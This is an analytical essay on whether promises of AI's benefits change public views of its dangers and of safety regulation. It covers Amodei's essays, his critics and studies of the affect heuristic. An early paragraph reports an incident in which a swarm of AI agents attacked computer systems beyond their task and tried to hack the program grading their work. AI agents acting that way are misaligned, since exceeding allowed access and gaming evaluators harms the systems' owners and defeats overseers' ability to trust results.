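Politicians' stated reasons may not be their real ones. A government that wanted to beat China, or that disliked all regulation, might have adopted the same policies and cited cancer cures only to justify them publicly. Counting speeches about cures therefore wouldn't show that the promise of cures changed any policy. Better evidence would come from comparing legislators who started with similar views but received different briefings, or similar countries where only one had a big campaign about AI's benefits. The critics also have to rule out other causes of the recent shift in focus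 toward AI's opportunities, such as the backlash against warnings about AI, which Amodei partly blames for the shift. Mowshowitz attributes that backlash mainly to a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, but also to people's tendency to treat each year without a disaster as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* is itself the best reply to the charge. After an opening paragraph about abundance, Amodei asks the industry to slow down and gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that from about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that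 was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, might be able to take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, to check that it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He was asking for slower progress, not a halt. He said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and he compared studying them with trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current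 models, so they could make good use of extra time.

In November Amodei again opened with the benefits, then proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new leading model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the model, and the government could block its release or even its training if the danger to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.

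These essays show that a person can expect enormous benefits from AI and still want strict rules and some delay. Some of Amodei's rivals responded well. Reece quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing that the industry should slow down and promising to give evaluators the same access. In June, Amodei had rejected the idea that AI companies merely have an image problem and argued that public concern was justified, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026). This suggests that he wasn't trying to make people relax. But the essays can't show how the promise of cures affects readers who know much less about the risks than Amodei does.

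### The speaker gains licence to build

Critics reply that a company can ask for limits while it goes on racing. Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing essays by technology executives, thinks Amodei means what he writes. But Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". By Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

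On this view, a company that considers its product dangerous uses the benefits to justify making it. Recruits, regulators and the public may give the company more freedom if they accept that justification, and a sincere speaker may win it more freedom than a cynical one. Amodei worried in 2024 about sounding like a propagandist, but being sincere wouldn't stop the justification from having this effect.

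Amodei's defense is what he calls the race to the top, in which a market leader can show that careful practices are possible and pressure its competitors to copy them. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits a tension, because a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

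Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He considers this a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), an anonymous LessWrong writer, infers from the company's behavior that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use up its lead doing alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, but concedes that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

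Researchers could test whether messages about benefits make people more willing to let a company take risks. They could tell randomly chosen groups about a company building a risky AI system, have some groups also read about the founder's hope of curing disease, and ask each group whether the company should be allowed to continue. They could also vary the speaker, since a doctor's hopes might have a different effect from those of an executive with shares to sell.

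Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In November he announced a six-week delay in training its next model and, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones. Lifland welcomed both and estimated their effects. In his group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants to make law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. By these very uncertain estimates, the wait he wants the government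 to impose would cause several times as much delay as the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

Karpf has similar doubts about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thinks evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work would eventually apply to join the company, while evaluators on matching pay would depend on funders who have a stake in its success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. Amodei's later proposal to require evaluators by law addresses the point about enforcement, but doesn't by itself settle who pays them.

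Karpf also predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they get in its way, and there is some evidence on each side. Mowshowitz recalls that the company used its preference for narrow rules as an argument against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he thought was already narrow. In October 2026 he discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill written by Anthropic, which would have overridden so much state law that he didn't think it clearly better than no bill (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. How Anthropic lobbies on a bill with those terms would be better evidence of how much it is willing to give up than anything Amodei has written about the benefits or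 the risks.

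## Two further views: that warnings do the damage, and that promises and warnings are both marketing

Amodei and the critics who fear loss of control agree that the public needs to hear about AI's dangers, but they disagree about what promises of AI's benefits do. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the warnings are the problem.

### Gloom and investment

On a podcast in January 2026, Huang complained that 90% of the messaging about AI was pessimistic. TechSpot quotes his worry that "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". He said the same investments would make AI more functional, productive and useful.

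Huang treats safety as one of several qualities that improve together as more money goes into AI. That is often true of ordinary faults. A company that pays to stop its model from inventing facts gets a safer product that is easier to sell. It's much less true of loss of control, because a system that gets better at breaking into other people's computers becomes both more capable and more dangerous. Few customers will pay extra for research into whether future models might deceive their developers, so someone has to fund that work separately, and warnings are one way to persuade them to.

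Suppose companies invest $100 million in AI and spend 2% of it, or $2 million, on alignment. Warnings then reduce investment by a tenth but lead the companies to spend 3% of the rest on alignment. Alignment spending rises to $2.7 million, while spending on everything else falls from $98 million to $87.3 million. In this example, Huang would be right about alignment only if the warnings left its share below about 2.2%.

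It also isn't obvious that the warnings have scared investors. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes AI as a major driver of recent US economic growth. Investment was plentiful despite the warnings, though it might otherwise have been even higher.

Some of Huang's other objections are unrelated to safety. In July he told Axios that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence policy, because overreacting could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). People who want AI to slow down would welcome slower adoption, or at least accept it. In September Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). If he is right, nobody needs to invest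 in preventing that outcome, and his January argument can only apply to lesser or later dangers.

Nvidia earns more when people invest more in AI, so Huang has an obvious interest in the view that warnings backfire, but people without that interest also hold it. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands. This argument depends on openness and competition being important sources of safety, not on investors being nervous. Openness and competition would be important to safety if outsiders found many of the faults that companies miss.

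Amodei accepts part of this, conceding in an August 2026 post on X that AI tends to concentrate power (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He blamed the technology, not regulation, because models improve as their developers spend more on building them. In his view, releasing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, mostly shifts power to whoever owns the most chips. He thinks good rules could reduce the risks, limit the power of the leading companies and still leave room for openly released models.

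Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, objects only to some warnings. He writes in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios are "primarily a vessel for fear" and don't show the way to realistic policy change. He takes failures of alignment seriously and finds it plausible that AI could break out of the systems meant to contain it. His complaint wouldn't apply to an efficacy message, such as a warning that described a likely accident and named a rule that could prevent it.

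### The airline comparison

Fortune's Catherina Gioino thinks warnings do harm by fixing a fear in people's minds. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (2026), she argues that airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising. Citing the historian Richard Popp, she says that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, since any of these might make people think of a crash.

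Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s with a campaign insisting that it was safe, during a wave of threats to hijack or bomb transatlantic flights. Then, in December 1988, 270 people died when a bomb destroyed one of the airline's planes above the Scottish town of Lockerbie. An aviation security expert told Gioino's readers that this finally convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe".

Gioino explains the effect with an example from the linguist George Lakoff. If you tell people not to think of an elephant, they have to picture one. In the same way, she says, Amodei implies that AI is unsafe whenever he presents Anthropic as the safe company. She describes an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house, facial recognition scanning a crowd, and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino thinks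 ordinary viewers came away with the idea that every AI company, including Anthropic, was bringing about a dystopia.

The history is weaker evidence than it looks. Popp's study, as summarized in UWM's *Rick Popp on Airline Advertising, Fear of Flight*, concerns what advertisers believed about frightened passengers, including that fear of flying was feminine and a sign of an underdeveloped psyche. Their rules about mountains may have been just as misguided. The industry also wasn't completely silent after Lockerbie. According to *Fly the Branded Skies*, the head of American Airlines told advertisers in 1991 that his company was ready to compete on safety, although the commercials he had in mind never appeared.

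Pan Am's campaign also differs from Amodei's warnings because it told passengers they were safe, which is closer to an optimism message. A bomb then destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie. Amodei says his industry's products could cause a catastrophe. If Lockerbie has a lesson for AI companies, it may be that they should avoid reassuring people about dangers they can't control.

The comparison assumes that something other than public warnings keeps the product safe. Airlines could leave safety out of their advertisements because the law required safety briefings anyway and airlines share what they learn from accidents. Passengers didn't have to be frightened into demanding either practice. The Associated Press, by contrast, calls the market for AI "unregulated". If AI companies stopped talking about danger, they would remove one of the pressures for rules before the rules were in place.

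An airline judges its advertising by whether people buy tickets. If Anthropic's advertisement left a viewer afraid of every AI company, it would have failed as marketing, but that viewer might well support stricter regulation. So even if Gioino is right that warnings fix the fear in people's minds, it doesn't follow that they lower the priority given to safety. They could still lower it if the fear made people give up, or if it drove customers from a careful company to a careless one that kept quiet, but Gioino doesn't argue that either happens. She does say that Anthropic's warnings and published safety policy impressed engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who help decide how much money and talent safety work gets.

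### Warnings as advertisements

Huang also thinks the people giving the warnings have something to sell. On the January podcast he said of AI company heads that "obviously they're advocating for themselves", as quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). In September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026) takes its title from what he said later that month about AI leaders who scare the public.

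This is hard to reconcile with his argument about investment, because companies that need investors seem to have little reason to issue warnings that frighten them. One answer is that a warning can hurt an industry and still help the company that gives it. A restaurant that warns people about dirty kitchens on its street may lead fewer people to eat out but attract more of those who still do.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects the marketing charge, distinguishes three versions of it in Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*:

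- **Hype.** AI that is smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to run your office. A promise to cure cancer advertises the same power.
- **Distraction.** The more newspapers write about extinction, the less space they have for harms that AI companies are already causing.
- **Regulatory capture.** If only a few big, well-connected companies can be trusted with a dangerous product, the government may shut out everyone else.

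Two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, while he and Altman were asking for regulation and independent testing, the Associated Press published a report on what they had to gain. It lists political influence before the midterm elections, money from selling shares to the public, and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. When the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in September and called for a pause, the companies used the occasion to highlight their own safety work.

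Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from present dangers, such as military AI that is already helping to kill people. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the big companies are making it harder for smaller rivals to grow by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chipmakers. "It's genius and they're all going to make a lot of money," he said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a shorter version of the Associated Press report. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training its most advanced models.

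A law could also create the wall Rolfes describes. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for outside testing, a company with revenue of $10 billion would hardly notice, while a startup with $5 million would have to close. But the law could exempt small developers. Amodei says Anthropic has supported policies that slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage.

Karpf doesn't think the warnings are merely hype. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he says that the people inside the companies believe what they are saying, but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe it. He points out that nearly all of the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a largely online movement devoted to clear thinking. A group like that can sincerely convince itself of something false.

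A week later, writing about Amodei's September essay, Karpf argued that an author's sincerity can be a good reason for stricter outside control. He says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei has consistently called for regulation that would give his company an advantage, such as making rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already uses. Karpf concludes that we should take the essay just seriously enough to stop entrusting its author with so much power. He would rather have the government enforce its own rules, and he cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could do far more to hold the industry liable for harm.

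President Trump is also suspicious of the warnings but draws the opposite conclusion about regulation. He called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China, and he has shunned new AI regulation. So the belief that warnings are marketing can lead to stricter rules or to none, and it can itself be marketing. Tyler Johnston argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", though he agrees that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings.

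### What Alexander's reply answers

Alexander's first argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He adds Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who began campaigning about the dangers in 2023. (Hinton is a slightly awkward example of an outsider, since he had to quit Google to do it.)

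The survey of conference authors is evidence against the view that the companies invented the danger. It also partly addresses Karpf's doubt about the Rationalists, because it covers far more than one online movement. The companies could still gain by repeating the warning, just as toothpaste companies use tooth decay to sell toothpaste even though dentists who don't sell it also worry about decay.

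Next, Alexander shows that the leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long discussion of AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. This is strong evidence that he is sincere. It also counts somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture, since he wanted companies to cooperate years before he had one to protect. But it doesn't settle Karpf's complaint that the particular rules Amodei proposes now would favor Anthropic.

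The people who resigned are even better evidence that the warnings are sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. They are unlikely to have risked that much money to advertise a former employer. Yet by the Associated Press's account, the companies turned even Coxon's resignation to their advantage, so a sincere warning can still work as marketing for someone else.

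Neither argument refutes Shoker's point, because stories about extinction could crowd out stories about military AI even if the people telling them are honest and even if independent experts agree with them.

Alexander's last argument, that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", does address the marketing charge directly, because it is about whether warnings are good for business. The evidence is mixed. Rolfes thinks the strategy is brilliant, and Gioino says that talk of safety reassures corporate buyers. But she also thinks it is alienating the public, and the Trump administration has dismissed it. According to a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, when a colleague of Amodei's at OpenAI proposed a coalition of AI companies in 2017, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how it would help them raise money and win. Brockman, at least, didn't see safety as a clever way to make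 money. Still, companies sometimes run foolish campaigns, so the warnings could be marketing even if they are bad marketing.

### When the audience distrusts the speaker

Karpf remarks that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. It will seem responsible to people who think he is the good one and like more hucksterism to people who think he is a huckster. Amodei said something similar in his August post. He denied that warnings had caused the public's gloom about AI, which he called "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He said this crisis was decades old and that people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to exploit them. He thought such people would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer, and wrote that the thing that will work "is actually curing cancer".

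Distrust of a speaker can make a warning much less informative. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then hears a scientist warn that it is. She believes the scientist would give this warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it were not, so she should raise her estimate to about 69%. Now suppose the warning comes from a company instead. She thinks the company would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% if it were not, because warnings attract investors, so she should raise her estimate only to about 22%. Likewise, if she thinks the company would promise a cure for cancer whatever the chances of finding one, the promise should barely change how likely she thinks a cure is.

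Changing the mix of good and bad news in a company's essays would have little effect on an audience like that, though changing the speaker could have a large one. Gioino's elephant suggests an exception, since people can picture the tombstones without trusting the speaker. But remembering an image is different from holding a belief that changes with the evidence.

The charge that warnings are marketing also removes their usual credibility advantage over promises. People tend to believe admissions that go against the speaker's own interest, so a chief executive who says his product is dangerous should be more credible than one who says it will cure cancer. But listeners who think warnings help sell the product have no reason to believe the warning more than the promise.

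## Whether hearing about benefits makes AI seem less dangerous

Critics of abundance visions worry more about people who believe a company's promises about AI than about people who distrust the company and can ignore them, because believers may come to fear AI less even though nobody has told them it is safe. Psychologists have found a similar effect with nuclear power and food preservatives, and usually explain it by the affect heuristic.

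"Affect" here means a feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Suppose a man reads that AI could find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and he feels slightly better about AI as a result. A pollster then asks him how dangerous AI is. He doesn't know enough to answer carefully and doesn't want to spend the time, so he relies on his overall feeling about AI, which is fairly good, and says the danger is fairly low, even though the article didn't discuss the danger. The shortcut should also work in reverse, so a warning that makes him feel worse about AI would lead him to expect less good from it.

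### The founding studies

In the 1970s, researchers noticed that people who think an activity is very beneficial tend to think it isn't very risky. This is odd, because riskier activities are probably slightly more beneficial on average. Societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so most of the dangerous things they keep are useful.

In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people tended to see less risk in activities they saw as more beneficial, and the pattern held under two ways of measuring it. It was also linked to people's overall feelings about an activity. Those who liked it tended to judge its benefits high and its risks low, and those who disliked it tended to do the opposite.

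Another possible explanation was that people asked "How risky is nuclear power?" were judging how risky it is on balance, after subtracting the benefits. They would then give a lower answer after learning of a new benefit, even if they thought a meltdown was just as likely as before.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to separate feeling from calculation by putting people under time pressure. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to chemical plants. About half the students had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. Students with no time to weigh pros and cons should rely more on feeling, which should make them more inclined to rate things with high benefits as low in risk.

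A correlation of −1 means that higher ratings of benefit always go with lower ratings of risk, 0 means there is no such link, and +1 means the two ratings always rise together. When calculated across students for each item, the correlation averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For nuclear power, it was −0.30 under time pressure and −0.07 without it.

In the same experiment, Finucane and colleagues found much stronger correlations when they averaged everyone's ratings and compared the 23 items with one another: −0.80 with time pressure and −0.75 without. This was partly because students rated cigarettes as high in risk and low in benefit, and solar power as the opposite. But the dispute about AI is about how different people see one technology, and on that measure the unhurried students showed only a weak link between risk and benefit. People who scroll past headlines about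 AI may be more like the hurried students.

Finucane and colleagues also tested messages directly. More than 200 University of Oregon students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Depending on the group, the texts said that the benefits were high, the benefits were low, the risks were high, or the risks were low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, said that it needs no imported oil and could supply almost unlimited electricity. The instructions said that the technologies also had risks, but set those aside for the time being.

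Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't listed any. In ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology, the rating that the text didn't address moved in the predicted direction. The two exceptions were texts that described the benefits as low, one about nuclear power and the other about food preservatives.

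Individual students were far less predictable than these averages. Each student rated three technologies, which made 657 trials in all. The text changed the rating it was aimed at in the intended direction in only half of them. The other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 34% of trials, moved the opposite way in 22%, and didn't move in 44%. If students had been changing their answers at random, the two directions should have been about equally common, but the predicted one was more common by about 12 percentage points.

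Finucane and colleagues put more weight on the 331 trials in which the text had changed the rating it was meant to change. In those trials, the predicted shift happened 45% of the time and the opposite shift 23% of the time. Focusing on these trials is reasonable, because a student who isn't persuaded that the benefits are high has no reason to feel better about the technology. However, which trials counted depended on the students' own reactions, so the comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment.

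### The replication

More than twenty years later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. They preregistered it and used a statistical method that accounts for each person giving several answers. The table shows how people changed their ratings of the quality their text didn't mention.

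| What the text said | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change, in points out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk rises | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |

As the critics predicted (top row), people who read only about benefits afterwards thought the technology less risky. Because every group read something, part of that drop could come from people answering the same question twice. Risk ratings also fell a little among people who read that benefits are low, when under the theory they should have risen, which suggests how large that part might be. The 0.48-point gap between the two groups is therefore a safer estimate of the effect of reading that benefits are high rather than low.

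Information about risks changed perceived benefits more than information about benefits changed perceived risks. A text about high risks lowered benefit ratings by a full point, so if people judge AI the way they judge nuclear power and natural gas, someone who stresses its dangers should expect audiences to doubt its benefits too. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may stir stronger feelings. They also offer a more sensible reason why news of low benefits didn't raise perceived risk: people may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

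Amodei's essays usually contain both promises and warnings, and neither experiment shows the effect of reading the two together. Efendic and colleagues gave 192 of their British participants information about both risks and benefits, but left this group out of the analysis because its responses couldn't be used to test the inverse link.

Their experiment confirms that a message about benefits can lower perceived risk, but they caution that feelings may not be the cause. People might be weighing the risk against the benefits when they rate it, or they might take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The difference matters for AI because a reader who weighs the two may still think researchers are as likely as before to lose control of it, but that the cures are worth the risk. An argument about how likely that loss of control is would be unlikely to change her view, because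 she already agrees about the odds.

Other work suggests that the inverse link is common but varies in strength. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) found it whether people judged risk and benefit together or separately, and in areas as different as health and money. Its strength was tied to cognitive reflection, roughly the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* (Watson, Zizzo and Fleming, 2016) found a weak link in a survey of British consumers about downloading files illegally. The correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books, so perceived benefit accounted for 2% to 4% of the variation in perceived risk.

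### Headlines about AI

The effect could be larger or smaller for AI than for natural gas. It could be larger because Finucane and colleagues expected people to rely on feelings most when a judgment is complex, and whether AI will escape human control is a very complex judgment. But many people have already heard a lot about AI, good and bad, so one more paragraph may not change how they feel.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest to testing this directly. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with their opening lines, while a control group saw none. One group's headlines were about AI destroying humanity or causing some other catastrophe, another's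 were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. To keep the writing style the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times.

Everyone then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In February, the question was how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in May they asked about the two separately. In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

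The experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, as Shoker and the AI Now Institute fear, and found that it mostly doesn't. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments.

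Concern about immediate harms didn't fall. In February it rose by 0.18 points on the five-point scale, as the affect heuristic would predict if the catastrophe headlines had made AI as a whole feel worse. In June it rose by 0.12 points, which was not significant after the same adjustment. The only sign of distraction came in May, when readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That difference just missed significance, and the larger June experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

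So worrying about one danger from AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about another, though whether newspapers have room for both is a separate question. But critics of abundance visions make a different claim, that hearing about benefits makes people worry less about danger. The ratings from the group that read about benefits could test this. The article charts them beside the other groups' ratings, but its text discusses whether one danger distracts from another, and it gives no estimate of how much the benefit headlines changed concern about either catastrophe or immediate harms.

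Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers can make the comparison. If the four groups in June were equal in size, each had about 1,200 people, enough to detect quite a small effect. If the affect heuristic applies to AI, readers of the benefit headlines should have rated both catastrophe and immediate harms lower than the control group did. If people judge benefits and dangers separately, only their ratings of the benefits should have changed. Participants in the May experiment also reported how they felt about AI, so the data might show whether their feelings changed along with their estimates of the danger, which Efendic and colleagues couldn't show for nuclear power.

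*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested the effect of using AI rather than reading about it. Among 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, those who used generative AI came away with more positive attitudes to it. The affect heuristic predicts that they would also see less risk in it. The paper reports only that subjective risk did not increase, which is consistent with either a decrease or no change. The study was also about automation, so it provides little evidence about fear of catastrophe.

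### Surveys of people who see both

If thinking about AI's benefits made most people see less danger in it, surveys should find that people who expect large benefits from AI fear it less. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) reports that some studies find this, but a growing number find that people rate both the benefits and the risks of AI as high.

Their own survey is of the second kind. Interviewers visited homes in all 31 of mainland China's provinces and regions between October 2024 and February 2025, and the main analysis covers 6,617 adults. On seven-point scales with a midpoint of 4, people rated AI's benefits at 4.97 on average and its risks at 4.50. The correlation between the two was +0.065, so knowing how beneficial someone thinks AI is would barely help you guess how risky they think it is.

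This doesn't rule out the affect heuristic for AI. The benefits in the survey were convenience, efficiency and lower costs, and the risks were things like lost jobs, invasions of privacy and biased algorithms. Respondents weren't weighing benefits as large as a cure for cancer against risks as large as the end of the world. In the full sample of 10,294, only about 12% had heard of generative AI such as ChatGPT, and household robots were the best-known product on the list. The analysis also left out people who answered "do not know" to key questions, who made up more than a third of the sample and may be the people who would have to rely on a general feeling.

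### What a correlation can hide

Even a perfect survey of this kind couldn't show how messages about AI's benefits affect people's sense of its risks. Suppose that people who follow the news about AI rate its benefits at 6 and its risks at 5, while people who don't follow it rate both at 4. Everyone then hears a message that raises their benefit rating by 1 and lowers their risk rating by half a point. The news followers move to 7 and 4.5, and the others to 5 and 3.5. The people who see more benefit still see more risk, so the correlation is as positive as before, even though the message made everyone less worried.

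Something like this may be happening in China. People there who rated their own AI literacy higher on a short questionnaire saw more benefit in AI (a correlation of 0.49) and also more risk (0.16). Familiarity with AI therefore raises both ratings. The correlations Ding and colleagues published imply that, among people with the same literacy score, the correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk is about −0.02, or practically zero. A habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer reads out would also raise both ratings, and adjusting for it might make the correlation negative.

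A negative correlation would be just as hard to interpret. In the Chinese survey, people who believed that automated systems act in their users' interests saw somewhat more benefit in AI and clearly less risk. That belief could produce a negative correlation even among people who had never heard AI's benefits publicized. News about risks could also produce one. Efendic and colleagues found that reading about risks lowers the benefits people see, so in a country with a lot of frightening news about AI, many people would rate its risks high and its benefits low, whether or not they had heard promises about it.

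### Which dangers could seem smaller

The critics' claim is well supported for some older technologies, at least in the few minutes after people read a short text. For AI, it is a reasonable guess that published experiments haven't yet confirmed, and it is probably a better guess for some dangers than for others.

The effect is most plausible for everyday harms like loss of privacy, which, like the risks of food preservatives, people can picture but can't easily measure. Some benefit messages might also reduce a particular worry through inference rather than feelings. A person who hears that AI will make the economy grow much faster may conclude that there will be plenty of jobs, but this would not change her views on privacy.

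Hearing about AI's benefits may have two opposite effects on people's fear of an AI catastrophe. The prospect of cured diseases could make AI seem friendlier, and so less likely to turn on us. But it also implies that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, and a system that can outdo every medical researcher in the world sounds capable of enormous damage. Scott Alexander's "hype" version of the marketing charge relies on the reverse inference, from danger to usefulness. The Chinese survey offers a little support for the second effect. People who thought automated systems competent tended to expect more benefit from AI (a correlation of 0.40), but not less risk (+0.04).

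Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought catastrophe much less likely than immediate harms before anyone tried to persuade them, so benefit messages had less room to lower their estimate. But reading five headlines raised that estimate, so these opinions aren't fixed. To learn whether visions of abundance make people complacent about losing control of AI, researchers will have to ask about that danger specifically.

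## Whether hearing about benefits lowers support for safety rules

People who come to think AI is less dangerous may still want it regulated, much as people who trust airlines still want planes inspected. Researchers therefore have to ask about the rules directly to learn how benefit messages affect support for them. Few have done so, and the most direct experiment is about electricity rather than AI.

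### Good news about AI and the climate

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups of about 430. Two groups read that AI could help the climate by cutting the energy used in American buildings. The cut might be about 8% by 2050, or 40% if energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power came with it. Two other groups read that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. The control group read nothing. Everyone then gave their opinions on scales from −100 to +100.

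| Opinion | Control group's average | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should help pay for AI-run heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| AI will be good for humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 | −10.5 |

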